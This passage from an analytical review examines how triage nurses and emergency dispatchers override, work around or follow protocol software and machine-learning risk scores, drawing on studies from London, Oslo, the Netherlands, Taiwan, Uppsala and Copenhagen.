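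### What the rules leave out

Braunschweiger's own example of a justified override is a man with a mild headache who says he has a condition that makes him lose consciousness quickly when he gets one. A mild headache gets an Alpha code. The condition needs a Charlie response, two levels higher, but ProQA has no answer that covers it. If the agency forbids overrides, the call-taker cannot use this information to change the code.

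London's rules used free text to record some of these facts. Call-takers were not to ask about haemophilia, chemotherapy, blood thinners or surgery in the past 72 hours, but if a caller mentioned one of these, they had to type it in for clinicians who might review the call. A service can also add a question, as London did for deformed limbs. But then every caller with the relevant complaint has to answer it, and there are far too many rare conditions to ask about in a minute.

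Choosing the wrong complaint at the start can do more damage, because that choice determines which questions follow. The Mayo Clinic's telephone software had 140 algorithms, generally one per symptom, and *Clinical decision support improves quality of telephone triage documentation* explains that the nurse began by choosing the one for the most urgent symptom. That works if the nurse knows which symptom is most urgent. Patterson lists reasons a caller may not say: callers diagnose themselves, don't know which symptoms matter, have several problems at once or are too upset.

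MPDS uses Protocol 26, "Sick Person", for vague complaints from patients without serious symptoms. This protocol accounted for about 11% of nearly six million calls in 2023, according to *Protocol 26* in the Journal of Emergency Dispatch. Almost every centre under review had at least a few cases in which dispatchers recorded a patient as unconscious or not breathing and then continued on this protocol. ProQA now displays a warning when a dispatcher chooses the protocol for an unconscious patient, but the dispatcher can click past the warning.

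Protocol 26 once had more exits to other complaints. Version 14 kept two, for bleeding and chest pain, because research found that patients whose abnormal breathing emerged only in later questions were less immediately ill than those whose callers mentioned it at the start. The rule is reasonable for the average patient but works badly for someone whose caller didn't think the breathing was worth mentioning.

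Catch-all categories can lead to both overtriage and undertriage. *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* reports that "undefined problem" made up 38% of all overtriage at one centre. In the Danish audit, "unclear problem" was the largest group among the deaths Andersen and colleagues reviewed, with 66 of 152. We would need to know the category's share of all calls to tell whether it is more dangerous than the others.

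Some callers can't answer the scripted questions. When London's call-takers did not understand a caller's language, they coded the call as an unknown problem until an interpreter joined. Staff at alarm centres often ring on behalf of a patient they cannot see. Other callers refuse to go through the script. *Raging Against the Protocols* (Braunschweiger, 2016) describes a class in which dispatchers complained that local people "just want us to send the ambulance". MPDS gives call-takers a little flexibility, since they may add unscripted questions but may not replace the written ones.

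### Changing the answers instead

Staff who disagree with a recommendation do not always override it. Wouters, Zwart and colleagues (2020), in *Tinkering and overruling the computer decision support system*, interviewed 24 triage nurses at nine Dutch out-of-hours centres about callers with a suspected heart problem, using recordings of calls to prompt their memory. The nurses listened to tone of voice and shortness of breath as well as the words, and formed a mental picture of the patient. When the software's recommendation did not fit that picture, they could overrule it, comply with it, pass responsibility to the GP, or "tinker" until the final recommendation matched their own assessment.

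Tinkering is a workaround in which users change the answers they enter so that the system produces the priority they want. It leaves no recorded override. In *Telehealth assessment by nurses is a high-level skill*, a commentary on the Dutch study, McGrath and Swift note that the more experienced nurses tinkered, while novices tended to follow the guidelines.

O'Cathain and colleagues had found much the same in England two decades earlier, with different software. As nurses got to know the system, they learned which guideline and which route through it would give the result they wanted. One spoke of "somehow making the guideline work for you". Some sites prohibited downgrades, which gave nurses a reason to work around recommendations they thought too high. Neither set of interviews can show how common workarounds are. Managers also chose most of the English nurses the researchers approached,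 so the sample may over-represent staff the managers thought well of.

Dispatchers sometimes record an "undefined problem" because they suspect something serious and want to send an ambulance without spending time on the category. Other misleading entries don't come from a clinical hunch. In Journal of Emergency Dispatch's *Patient Symptom Foremost*, a Texas supervisor described a shooting in which nobody was hurt but someone had trouble breathing. The call-taker had moved to the breathing protocol, and the supervisor had her change back to the gunshot protocol, "which pulls a larger response". In London, the rules required such entries. For suspected meningitis, call-takers could skip the questions, enter "unknown" for whether the patient was alert and breathing normally, and select the meningitis code. In those records, "unknown" may mean that the caller didn't know or that nobody asked.

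Workarounds make the recorded override rate too low. Suppose nurses disagree with 100 of 1,000 recommendations, overrule 40 of them, and change answers to get a different recommendation for the other 60. The service records an override rate of 4% and compliance of 96%, although staff rejected 10% of the recommendations based on honest answers. In ProQA, which allows only upward overrides, a call-taker who gets a lower code by changing an answer leaves no record of the disagreement. The rules that staff work around most often may be the last to get fixed, because the records show no disagreement with them.

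The symptoms nurses enter later become training data for AI. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 callers with chest pain, 800 are not sweating. Of those 800, 50 sound so ill that nurses enter "sweating" to get an ambulance sent, and 20 of those 50 are having a heart attack.

| | Callers | Heart attacks | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweating, as callers reported it | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Not sweating, as callers reported it | 800 | 40 | 5% |
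| Sweating, as nurses entered it | 250 | 60 | 24% |
| Not sweating, as nurses entered it | 750 | 20 | 2.7% |

A model trained on the entries would estimate a 2.7% risk for callers who are not sweating, when the true figure is 5%. At a threshold of 3%, it would wrongly deny all of them high priority. The 2.7% would look correct when tested on more records from the same service, because those records contain the same workaround. The error would appear once nurses stopped changing the answers, perhaps because they trusted the new system, or when another service adopted the model.

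How much protocols lose by limiting judgement also depends on how good nurses' hunches are, but the evidence on this conflicts. In London, overrides that raised a patient's urgency did not pick out sicker patients, while *Telephone triage of patients with chest discomfort*, a Dutch thesis, found that overruling the software made triage safer.

### A learned score from the same answers

In *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019) tested how much more a computer could get out of the answers that a protocol collects. Dispatch nurses in Sweden's Uppsala region used a local system similar in structure to MPDS. The answers determined a priority, and the nurse made the final decision. The study used records of 38,203 adults whom ambulances took to emergency departments. The researchers trained their models on patients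 from 2016 and 2017 and tested them on patients from 2018.

The models used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier trees. Their inputs were 59 complaint categories, 1,592 question-and-answer combinations, the protocol's recommended priority, and facts that a scripted protocol rarely uses, such as the time of the call, the distance to hospital and the patient's earlier calls. One model predicted hospital admission, another predicted critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), and a third predicted death within two days. The researchers averaged the three predictions into a single risk score.

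They compared scores by concordance, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome ranked above one who did not. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The results for 2018 were:

| | Nurse's priority | Score from dispatch data | NEWS | Score from ambulance data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Critical care | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
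| Death within two days | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The score from dispatch data predicted all three outcomes better than the nurses' priorities did. It also predicted hospital admission better than NEWS, which needs a crew at the bedside. But concordance somewhat overstates the score's advantage over the nurses, because they had only four priority levels. Many pairs of patients therefore tied, and a tie counts as half right.

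Spangler and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by using the score to sort the patients into four groups of the same sizes as the nurses' groups. Of the 1,353 patients whom nurses had given the lowest priority, 4.4% (about 60 people) needed critical care or died in hospital. In the score's lowest group, 1.0% (about 14 people) did.

The score was worse than the nurses at finding patients who needed treatment from the ambulance crew. Crews drove 6.1% of the score's lowest group to hospital with lights and sirens, compared with 1.7% of the nurses' lowest group. Spangler and colleagues give the example of patients with severe allergic reactions, who need an ambulance fast but often need little hospital care once the crew has treated them. A model trained on hospital outcomes will tend to rank these patients too low, so the nurses may have been better at a task the score was not trained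 to do. A later Swedish trial examined whether dispatchers make better decisions when they have such a score.

The study's methods and records predate the current generation of AI, but it shows where a learned model can be less rigid than a protocol. In a protocol, one decisive answer usually sets the priority level, whereas a model can add up several weak signs that would not raise the priority individually. A model can also rank patients within a level, which would help with the many breathing calls that share Mrs Hall's code. It can partly correct a poor choice of complaint, because the complaint is only one of its many inputs.

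However, it can't recover the questions that the poor choice left out. The Uppsala models also had no field for the headache patient's condition, and they could not use a gasp that the nurse heard but did not enter. If a nurse changed an answer, the models treated the new answer as correct. Spangler and colleagues suggested adding free-text notes and call recordings, and some newer systems do process the call audio. A model that processes the audio could detect the gasp, while one that uses only a transcript would probably miss it. Neither can use a fact that never comes up in the call, and what comes up still depends largely on the script.

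A learned model is also harder to repair than a protocol. When London's managers recognised the danger of deformed limbs, they could add a question and order an override. Spangler and colleagues' models were difficult to interpret, and updating them required the full original dataset. Even after retraining, a condition that appears in only a handful of past calls would barely change the score. Spangler and colleagues therefore recommended using such scores only under guidelines that let staff override them when a factor the model leaves out is important.

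## When staff overrule a protocol, are they right?

Letting staff override a risk score helps only if they can recognise when the score leaves out something important. Researchers have tested this with ordinary protocols by comparing the priorities that staff changed with what turned out to be wrong with the patients. The changes clearly improved triage in some services but made no visible difference in others. Much of this disagreement depends on whether staff raised or lowered patients' priority and which outcome the researchers counted.

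### Raising the priority

*Accuracy of emergency medical dispatchers' subjective ability* (Clawson, Olola and colleagues, 2007) examined a year of calls to the London Ambulance Service, which used MPDS. It compared calls that dispatchers raised from Charlie to Delta with calls they left at Charlie, and calls they raised from Delta to Echo with calls they left at Delta. If dispatchers can sense that a patient is sicker than the answers suggest, the raised calls should have included more seriously ill patients. The researchers checked whether the patient was in cardiac arrest and whether the crew "blued in", meaning they thought the patient ill enough to rush to hospital.

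Clawson and colleagues reported odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome in the raised calls by the odds in the calls left alone. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For calls raised from Charlie to Delta, the odds ratio for blueing in was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.34 to 2.33. For cardiac arrest it was 0 (0 to 41). Results were similar for calls raised from Delta to Echo, with odds ratios of 1.17 (0 to 7.12) for blueing in and 0 (0 to 70) for cardiac arrest. They concluded that dispatchers cannot accurately perceive when a patient needs more than the MPDS questions indicate.

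The intervals are too wide for that conclusion. The raised patients' odds of being rushed to hospital could have been anywhere from a third of the other patients' odds to more than twice as high. We would expect an interval that wide if crews had rushed only about five of the raised patients to hospital. With so few, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the raised patients had about four times the odds of the others. The result for cardiac arrest is weaker still. None of the raised patients was in arrest, which gives an odds ratio of 0, but the upper limit of 41 means that finding none was unsurprising.

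A fourfold difference is a demanding standard. In the American data from Levy and colleagues, the odds of time-critical treatment were only about 1.6 times as high for Delta patients as for Charlie patients. The London study was too small to detect a 1.6-fold difference, so MPDS's own distinction between the two levels could have failed a similar test.

Clawson also had a stake in the answer, since he invented MPDS and, according to EMS1's *Q&A* with him, co-founded the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch. That is a reason to check whether the figures support the conclusion, though not to doubt the figures themselves. They support only a weaker conclusion, that London's dispatchers were probably not spectacularly good at spotting patients whom the protocol had underrated. Even the Academies' own journal has been more cautious. In a column there, Braunschweiger cited the London study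 and defended limited overrides, on the grounds that protocols rest on probabilities and "nothing can replace the human brain". The two positions are compatible, since a few well-judged overrides a year would not show up in an average.

*Validation of NEWS2 as a triage tool for ambulance transport requests* (Græsli, Christensen and Toussaint, 2026) analysed a much larger sample of 36,865 requests made in Oslo between December 2018 and December 2020. A health professional had already assessed each patient, so the operator could enter vital signs in an electronic form. The form computed NEWS2, the current version of NEWS, and recommended code A (the most urgent) for a score of 7 or more, H for 5 or 6, and V1 for anything lower. In 17% of cases, it automatically raised the code because of certain warning signs, such as ongoing chest pain or one very abnormal reading. Operators could then change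 the code, with no set criteria for doing so. They changed 23% of codes, raising 20% and lowering about 3%.

The operators' upgrades had little visible connection with death within 30 days. In cardiac, neurological and intoxication cases, patients whose code the operator had raised died at about the same rate as those whose code stayed the same. Patients whose code the operator had lowered generally died more often. Taken at face value, these results mean the operators were poor at both upgrading and downgrading.

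But death within 30 days is a poor test of urgency. A patient with a treatable heart attack may need a hospital quickly and still be alive a month later, so an operator who correctly raised the code would get no credit. A patient in the last days of a terminal illness may have a very high score and gain nothing from a faster ambulance. If an operator correctly lowered that patient's code, the death would still count against the decision. Græsli and colleagues suggest that some of the downgraded patients were in this position. Deaths within a day would probably be a better guide to whether speed mattered, but there were only 197 of them, compared with 2,694 within 30 days.

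The upgrades also made the codes less useful for choosing whom to send an ambulance to next, because more patients shared the same code. Mortality figures don't measure this effect. NEWS2 put 76% of the patients in the lowest band, yet almost half of the journeys with a recorded time to hospital had code H, the middle level. The form's automatic upgrades account for some of this difference. Patients with code H reached hospital in a median of 55 minutes, compared with 85 for V1.

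### Changes in both directions

Dutch triage nurses can raise or lower the urgency level assigned under the Netherlands Triage Standard. Three studies by overlapping groups of researchers compared that level with the final one, using diagnoses they later collected from the patients' own GPs.

*Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack* covered 1,269 people who called nine centres between 2014 and 2016 with symptoms of a stroke or transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. Researchers listened to the recorded calls without knowing the diagnoses. Half of the callers had had a stroke or TIA, and another 5% had a different life-threatening condition. A sister study covered 2,023 people who called the same centres in the same years with chest discomfort. Of these, 14% had a heart attack, unstable angina or another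 life-threatening condition. Spek and colleagues, who studied the 1,833 breathless callers described earlier, report the accuracy figures for chest discomfort alongside their own.

The table counts a caller as flagged if the level was U1 or U2. The stroke study also accepted U3 (help within three hours) as fast enough for a TIA or minor stroke. The last two rows are calculated from the published rates and are approximate.

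| | Suspected stroke | Chest discomfort | Shortness of breath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers who were seriously ill | 55% | 14% | 17% |
| Sensitivity, software alone | 72% | 73% | 56% |
| Sensitivity after overruling | 86% | 86% | 54% |
| Specificity, software alone | 48% | 43% | 61% |
| Specificity after overruling | 40% | 34% | 65% |
| Net change in seriously ill callers given enough urgency | +98 | +35 | −5 |
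| Net change in other callers given high urgency | +44 | +140 | −63 |

Triage of suspected strokes became much safer when nurses overruled the protocol. The study concluded that efficiency did not suffer, because the confidence intervals for the two specificities overlapped. That test is too lenient here because both figures come from the same patients. A patient-by-patient comparison would probably show that the fall in specificity from 48% to 40% was real. Still, the nurses made fewer than one unnecessary upgrade for every two additional seriously ill callers they identified. Under the earlier rule for weighing the two errors, this is worthwhile even if an undertriage is only half as bad as an overtriage.

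For chest discomfort, sensitivity rose by almost as much, but staff made about four unnecessary upgrades for each additional seriously ill caller they identified. Overruling was therefore worthwhile if undertriaging a caller is more than four times as bad as overtriaging one. Most services would accept that trade-off when they have spare appointments and ambulances.

Nurses lowered more urgency levels than they raised, although breathless callers were an exception. The small fall in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, but the gain in specificity was clear. Overall, the nurses took 68 callers out of the high-urgency group, 5 of whom were seriously ill. A random 68 from that group would have included about 15 seriously ill callers, so the nurses were not choosing at random. But they used this skill to spare the service unnecessary urgent visits, not to find the many seriously ill callers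 the software had missed. If the loss of five was not due to chance, the overrides did more good than harm only if an undertriage is less than about 13 times as bad as an overtriage.

Spek and colleagues suggest that nurses treat these complaints differently because they have learned to fear some more than others. Serious incidents at Dutch centres most often involve missed heart attacks, so nurses are more inclined to raise the level when a caller has chest pain. Nurses presumably also know that stroke symptoms are often serious. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not ask the nurses for their reasons.

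The pandemic is another possible explanation, because the breathless callers rang while it was under way. *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on the accuracy of telephone triage* (Spek, Dobbe and colleagues, 2024) compared calls from spring 2019 with calls from the first wave in spring 2020. The final urgency level correctly identified 64% of seriously ill breathless callers before the pandemic and 60% during it, a difference well within chance. Sensitivity for breathlessness was therefore already low before the pandemic. The study did not separate the software's levels from the nurses' changes, so overruling may still have worked better before COVID-19.

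In about 20% of all calls in the stroke study, the nurse had clearly overruled the software without entering a new level. For example, the screen might still show U3 while the nurse was telling the caller that an ambulance was coming. Since nurses overruled 42.6% of recommendations, nearly half of their overrides may have gone unrecorded, not counting workarounds. Three experienced GPs, who did not know the diagnoses, worked out the final level in these calls. If they settled unclear cases in the nurses' favour, the accuracy after overruling is somewhat too high.

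The selection of calls may also have favoured the nurses. The researchers identified suspected strokes from diagnosis codes and keywords in the centres' records, so they were less likely to include a caller whose stroke nobody suspected and whose notes mentioned only dizziness or a fall. Including such callers would have lowered the sensitivity of both the software and the nurses, but probably more for the nurses, because a nurse who doesn't suspect a stroke has no reason to raise the level.

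### Lowering the priority of injured children

Nurses in Taiwan used overrides mainly to correct overtriage. *Validation of a five-level triage system in pediatric trauma* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) covers 45,364 injured children seen at six emergency departments between 2015 and 2019. Software computed each child's level on the Taiwan Triage and Acuity Scale from the complaint, how the injury happened and the vital signs. The nurse could then change the level but had to record a reason. Nurses changed 1,144 levels (2.52%), making 1,095 less urgent and 49 more urgent.

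In 1,083 of the 1,144 changes, the nurse's noted reason was that the child had an abnormal heart rate, breathing rate or oxygen reading but looked well and had been in a minor accident. Nurses attributed 447 of these cases to fear or distress and 80 to severe pain. Children under three accounted for 945 of the changes. The median heart rate was 150 among children whose level changed and 101 among the rest.

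The scale's explicit threshold for a fast pulse is 140. Small children have faster hearts than adults, and a toddler who has fallen over and is screaming at a stranger can easily pass 140 without being in danger. The nurse could see the screaming and the small cut that had caused it, but the software had only the pulse. Liu and colleagues point out that triage scales were designed for adults and later adapted for children, and they suggest giving vital signs less weight at younger ages. This might remove the need for many of these overrides.

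The nurses chose well. Only 30 of the 1,144 children whose level they changed, or 2.6%, were admitted or died in the emergency department. By comparison, hospitals admitted 10.7% of all the children whom the software had placed at level 2, where most of the downgrades started, and 5.6% of those at level 3. Nine of the 1,144 went to intensive care and one died, though some of these may have been among the 49 whose level the nurses had raised.

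After the nurses' changes, the C-statistic for admission rose from 0.75 to 0.77, and for emergency surgery from 0.84 to 0.85. The C-statistic, or concordance, is also the measure used for the Uppsala risk scores. Liu and colleagues calculated it from models that also included the child's age and sex, the type of hospital and arrival by ambulance, so the triage level alone would score differently. The gains look small partly because nurses left more than 97% of levels unchanged. A single-hospital study of 37,961 children in Japan, which Liu and colleagues cite, also found that the triage level matched admission rates better after nurses adjusted it.

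This is good evidence that nurses can recognise one common type of false alarm. It is much weaker evidence on whether they can find injured children whom the software has underrated. The closest parallel to the dispatcher who hears a patient gasping is the 34 cases in which a child had normal vital signs but looked acutely ill, but these are too few to judge.

### Why the results differ

The shares in this table are percentages of all recommendations.

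| | Cases | Changed | Raised | Lowered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, emergency calls | One year of calls | – | Upgrades only | – | No detectable difference from calls left alone |
| Oslo, transport requests | 36,865 | 23% | 20% | 3% | Upgrades barely related to death; more deaths after downgrades |
| Netherlands, suspected stroke | 1,269 | 42.6% | 28.7% | 13.9% | Sensitivity up 14 points, specificity down 8 |
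| Netherlands, chest discomfort | 2,023 | 13.2% | 11.0% | 2.2% | Sensitivity up 13 points, specificity down 9 |
| Netherlands, shortness of breath | 1,833 | 30.2% | 12.4% | 17.7% | Sensitivity about the same, specificity up 4 points |
| Taiwan, injured children | 45,364 | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2.4% | C-statistic for admission up from 0.75 to 0.77 |

The override rate is a poor guide to whether overrides improve triage. Nurses in Taiwan changed one triage level in 40 and improved triage, while Dutch nurses changed almost a third of the levels for breathless callers but did not identify more of the seriously ill. Override rates also depend on local habits. In Taiwan, nurses changed 1.5% of levels at academic medical centres and 4.1% at district hospitals. After Liu and colleagues adjusted for the children's age, vital signs and injuries, the odds of a change were still almost nine times as high at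 the district hospitals. They suggest that nurses at the large centres disagree with the software less often because they see more critically injured children.

The information available to staff probably explains more. A nurse in Taiwan had the child in the room and could see what had caused the software's mistake. A London dispatcher could only hear a caller, who often wasn't the patient, and the MPDS questions already covered the most obvious danger signs. The dispatcher needed a further clue to override the protocol, such as an audible gasp or an unusual medical history, and most calls may not contain one. Oslo's operators were talking to a colleague who had assessed the patient, which should have helped. But the form already took the vital signs into account, and operators may have upgraded some cases because the colleague pressed hard for an ambulance.

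Dutch nurses also had more time and could ask a doctor. Calls about suspected stroke lasted about seven minutes, and the nurse consulted a GP in 59% of them. The improvement in the stroke study therefore reflects the work of both nurses and doctors, and a service that let nurses overrule the protocol without access to a doctor might not get the same result. GPs also took part in 48% of the calls about breathlessness, but sensitivity did not improve there, so having a doctor available is not enough either.

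Staff in London could only upgrade patients, so their overrides could find underrated patients but not correct overtriage. When staff can move patients both ways, they can correct either kind of error, but their good and bad changes can cancel out in the totals. Among the breathless callers, the net loss of five seriously ill patients could mean that nurses wrongly lowered five and correctly raised none, or that they wrongly lowered 40 and correctly raised 35. The second case would be a strong argument for keeping upgrades and restricting downgrades.

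Whether a nurse's suspicion proves right also depends on how common serious illness is among the callers. Among callers whom the Dutch software rated below urgent, 42% of those with suspected stroke were seriously ill, compared with 9% of those with chest discomfort. Suppose the odds of serious illness are three times as high when a nurse is suspicious. Then 68% of the callers who raised suspicion would be seriously ill in the stroke group, and 23% in the chest discomfort group. Among the additional callers whom nurses moved into the urgent group, the actual shares were about 69% and 20%. Nurses may therefore have been almost as perceptive about chest discomfort as about stroke, even though their upgrades for chest discomfort looked far more wasteful.

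Rare outcomes also make a study less conclusive. Only 5.4% of the children in Taiwan needed admission, but the study included more than 45,000 children, so there were still over 2,400 admissions to analyze. In London, cardiac arrest was so rare among the calls in question that even very perceptive dispatchers might not have raised any call that involved one.

### When an override changes the outcome

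An override changes the patient's care, which can change the outcome that researchers use to judge the override. Suppose that 6 in every 100 patients left at a Charlie code are in serious danger when the crew examines them. A dispatcher raises 100 other Charlie calls to a higher priority, and 12 of those patients would be in serious danger if they waited as long. The dispatcher has therefore picked a group with twice the risk. But the faster ambulance arrives in time to stop 6 of the 12 from getting that ill, so crews find 6 in 100 patients in serious danger in both groups. A researcher who compared the groups would wrongly conclude that the dispatcher had no skill.

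The Oslo results fit this pattern and useless upgrades equally well. Operators may have picked out sicker patients and brought them to hospital about half an hour sooner, and the earlier treatment may have reduced their death rate to that of everyone else. Or operators may have raised codes more or less at random. Græsli and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not account for the code's effect on mortality. The higher death rate after downgrades is just as ambiguous, since some of these patients may have been dying whatever anyone did, and others may have died because they waited.

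The effect can also make an override look more accurate than it was. A crew that has driven to a call with lights and sirens may expect a sicker patient and be quicker to rush that patient to hospital, which would make the dispatcher look right. In Taiwan, doctors saw the children according to the level the nurse had chosen, although the triage notes also showed them the original level. A doctor who expects a minor injury may order fewer tests and send the child home sooner. Liu and colleagues also counted length of stay and cost as outcomes, and both depend partly on how urgently the staff treated the child. Whether a child has emergency surgery within 90 minutes depends less on the doctor's discretion, and the nurses' changes improved predictions of it only slightly.

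An override is less likely to change a diagnosis. A major stroke remains a stroke whether the patient reaches hospital in one hour or three, so the Dutch stroke results are more trustworthy than those from London or Oslo. A TIA is harder to diagnose because the symptoms may be gone before anyone examines the patient. A caller with a high urgency level is more likely to have hospital tests soon enough for a specialist to recognise it. If a nurse lowered a patient's urgency level and nobody later diagnosed the TIA, the study would have counted the downgrade as correct. The researchers reduced this problem by checking GP records for up to a month for signs of another attack.

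The breathlessness study is more likely than the stroke study to have misclassified useful upgrades as unnecessary. Spek and colleagues counted COVID-19, pneumonia and flare-ups of asthma or chronic lung disease as life-threatening only if the patient needed hospital admission or oxygen at home within 24 hours. These illnesses made up 193 of the 305 life-threatening cases. If a nurse raised the urgency level of a caller with asthma, and prompt treatment by a GP kept the caller out of hospital, the researchers would have recorded a mild illness and an unnecessary upgrade. Some of the difference between the breathlessness and stroke results may therefore come from how the researchers defined serious illness rather than from what the nurses could hear.

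## Do dispatchers follow AI advice, and would patients gain if they did?

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by running the model on every case and randomly hiding its advice from staff in about half of them. The two groups of patients then differ only by chance, not because a nurse thought some sounded worse. Both randomised trials in the review by Lee and colleagues worked this way. In Copenhagen, dispatchers recognised cardiac arrests about as often and as fast with alerts as without them. In central Sweden, dispatchers usually sent the ambulance to the patient the model ranked highest, and their choices improved slightly.

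### An alarm during the call

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a model on emergency calls in Copenhagen between September 2018 and December 2019. The model recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second from an automatic transcript of the call. When the probability passed a set threshold, a program randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or only recorded the time. About 70% of the dispatchers were nurses and the rest were paramedics.

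The alert appeared prominently on the main screen, but dispatchers could keep working without responding to it. It came with no reasons or confidence level, according to *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), two of whose authors also worked on the trial. Under the protocol, the dispatcher had to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, and could then dismiss the alert. A dispatcher who accepted it sent an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle and coached the caller in CPR.

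The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the model suspected an arrest and the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry later confirmed one.

| | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 336 | 318 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 304 (90.5%) | 296 (93.1%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.70 minutes | 1.71 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 61.9% | 64.8% |
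| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.48 minutes | 2.52 minutes |
| Patient's circulation returned | 28.9% | 31.8% |

All of these differences could easily be due to chance. For recognition, the reported p-value was 0.15, and the counts give a 95% confidence interval from about 2 percentage points worse with alerts to about 7 points better.

The trial had little chance of showing an improvement in recognition. Blomberg and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. If the alerts had halved the number of missed arrests, the trial would have had about a two-in-three chance of detecting the improvement.

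The baseline was high because the trial included only calls that the model had flagged. Across all the calls the model processed, dispatchers recognised 77.5% of arrests. When a caller's words are clear enough to trigger the model, they are usually clear enough for the dispatcher too. In the group that received alerts, dispatchers missed 22 of 318 arrests, compared with about 30 expected at the hidden group's rate. The best guess is therefore that the alerts prevented about eight missed arrests in 16 months, though the true number could be zero.

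Speed is a better test of whether dispatchers used the alerts because it had more room to improve, as the model typically flagged an arrest about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised it. Dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared on the screen, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when it was hidden. The alert therefore made almost no difference to speed, even in the many calls where the dispatcher was about to reach the same conclusion.

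### Was it reasonable to ignore the alerts?

Across all 169,049 calls it processed, the model found more arrests than the dispatchers did, but it also raised far more false alarms.

| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The small difference between the two specificities produces many more false alarms because only 1,110 of the calls concerned a confirmed arrest that the ambulance crew had not witnessed. Among the other 168,000 or so calls, a specificity of 97.4% means about 4,400 false alarms, compared with about 700 at 99.6%.

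Blomberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had acted on every alert in the trial, including the hidden ones. Dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests, 22 in the group shown alerts and 32 in the group whose alerts were hidden. They would also have sent a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more patients who were not in arrest, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. In the other 2,764 of the 4,283 false alerts, the patient had already received a full response.

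In the same data, an alert that contradicted the dispatcher was weak evidence of an arrest. Of these alerts, 54 were correct and 1,519 were wrong, so only 3.4% were correct, compared with 17.8% of all alerts. The overall figure was higher because most of the correct alerts concerned arrests that the dispatcher recognised anyway. A dispatcher who had listened to the caller and decided that the patient was not in arrest would therefore usually have been right to stand by that decision.

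Under the cost-ratio rule, however, sending a full response to all these patients would still be worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending a full response unnecessarily. Many people would put the ratio higher, but recognising an arrest does not always save the patient. Sujan, Thimbleby and Habli (2022) report in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* that between 2.2% and 12% of patients whom British ambulance services try to resuscitate survive to leave hospital. If recognition during the call saved one in 20 of the 54 patients, it would save two or three lives, with about 560 extra responses for each. In Copenhagen, dispatchers started CPR instructions in only about 69% of the arrests they recognised, which would reduce the benefit further.

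The 1,519 responses are about three a day and would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. A service with spare ambulances could probably accept that increase, but one short of them might not.

Asking again about consciousness and breathing takes far fewer resources than sending a full response. If it takes 15 seconds, dispatchers would spend seven minutes checking 28 false alarms for each additional arrest they found. So dispatchers who ignored an alert without asking again were probably making a mistake, unless the caller had just given a clear answer. But asking again would not have found all 54 arrests, because it helps only if the caller gives a better answer the second time.

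Nobody knows how often dispatchers asked, or why the alerts had so little effect. Sujan and colleagues note that the trial did not investigate the reasons, and Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, knew of no empirical study that had. Amann and colleagues suspect that dispatchers distrusted the system because it gave many false alarms and no explanations.

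The number of alerts is a less convincing explanation. In *Problems and Barriers Related to the Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support*, an interview study, a quality manager complained that hospital software produces so many alerts that staff can no longer follow them up. In Copenhagen, only about five alerts a day appeared on screens across the whole dispatch centre, and about one of them was correct. Only about two alerts a month were for arrests that the dispatcher would otherwise have missed. An individual dispatcher could easily have worked for a year without seeing one of these, but would have seen several false alarms.

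In hindsight, Blomberg and colleagues thought they should have trained dispatchers more to improve compliance. They also recommended making the model more specific, which seems the better remedy because dispatchers would have more reason to trust its alerts. Training would do most good if it taught dispatchers to question the caller again after every alert rather than simply accept it. According to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, by Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, Copenhagen has used the system since autumn 2020, although the trial had found no clear benefit.

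### Missing calls and missing alarms

The program randomised 5,242 calls, but the main analysis excluded 4,588 of them. Of the excluded calls, 4,283 were false alerts. In most of the other 305, an alert could not have helped or could not be fairly tested, for example because somebody had already started CPR or the ambulance crew had witnessed the arrest.

Leaving out false alerts is reasonable for measuring recognition, since there was no arrest to recognise. But those calls would also show whether the alerts made dispatchers send more unnecessary ambulances. Blomberg and colleagues report what would have happened if dispatchers had acted on every false alert, not how their responses differed between the two groups. If dispatchers sent no more ambulances when they saw a false alert, they may have been ignoring all alerts or judging them well. If they did send more, the alerts led to unnecessary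 dispatches that the main results leave out. The published figures don't show which of these happened, so they don't fully support the common summary that Copenhagen's dispatchers "did not comply".

The model also processed only 169,049 of the 226,130 calls received (74.7%) because its servers were too small for the load. The gaps were spread evenly across the day and affected calls with and without arrests equally, so they should not have biased the comparison. In daily use, however, a model that finds 85.0% of arrests in the calls it processes, but processes only 74.7% of calls, would find about 63% of all arrests, which is fewer than the dispatchers found on their own.

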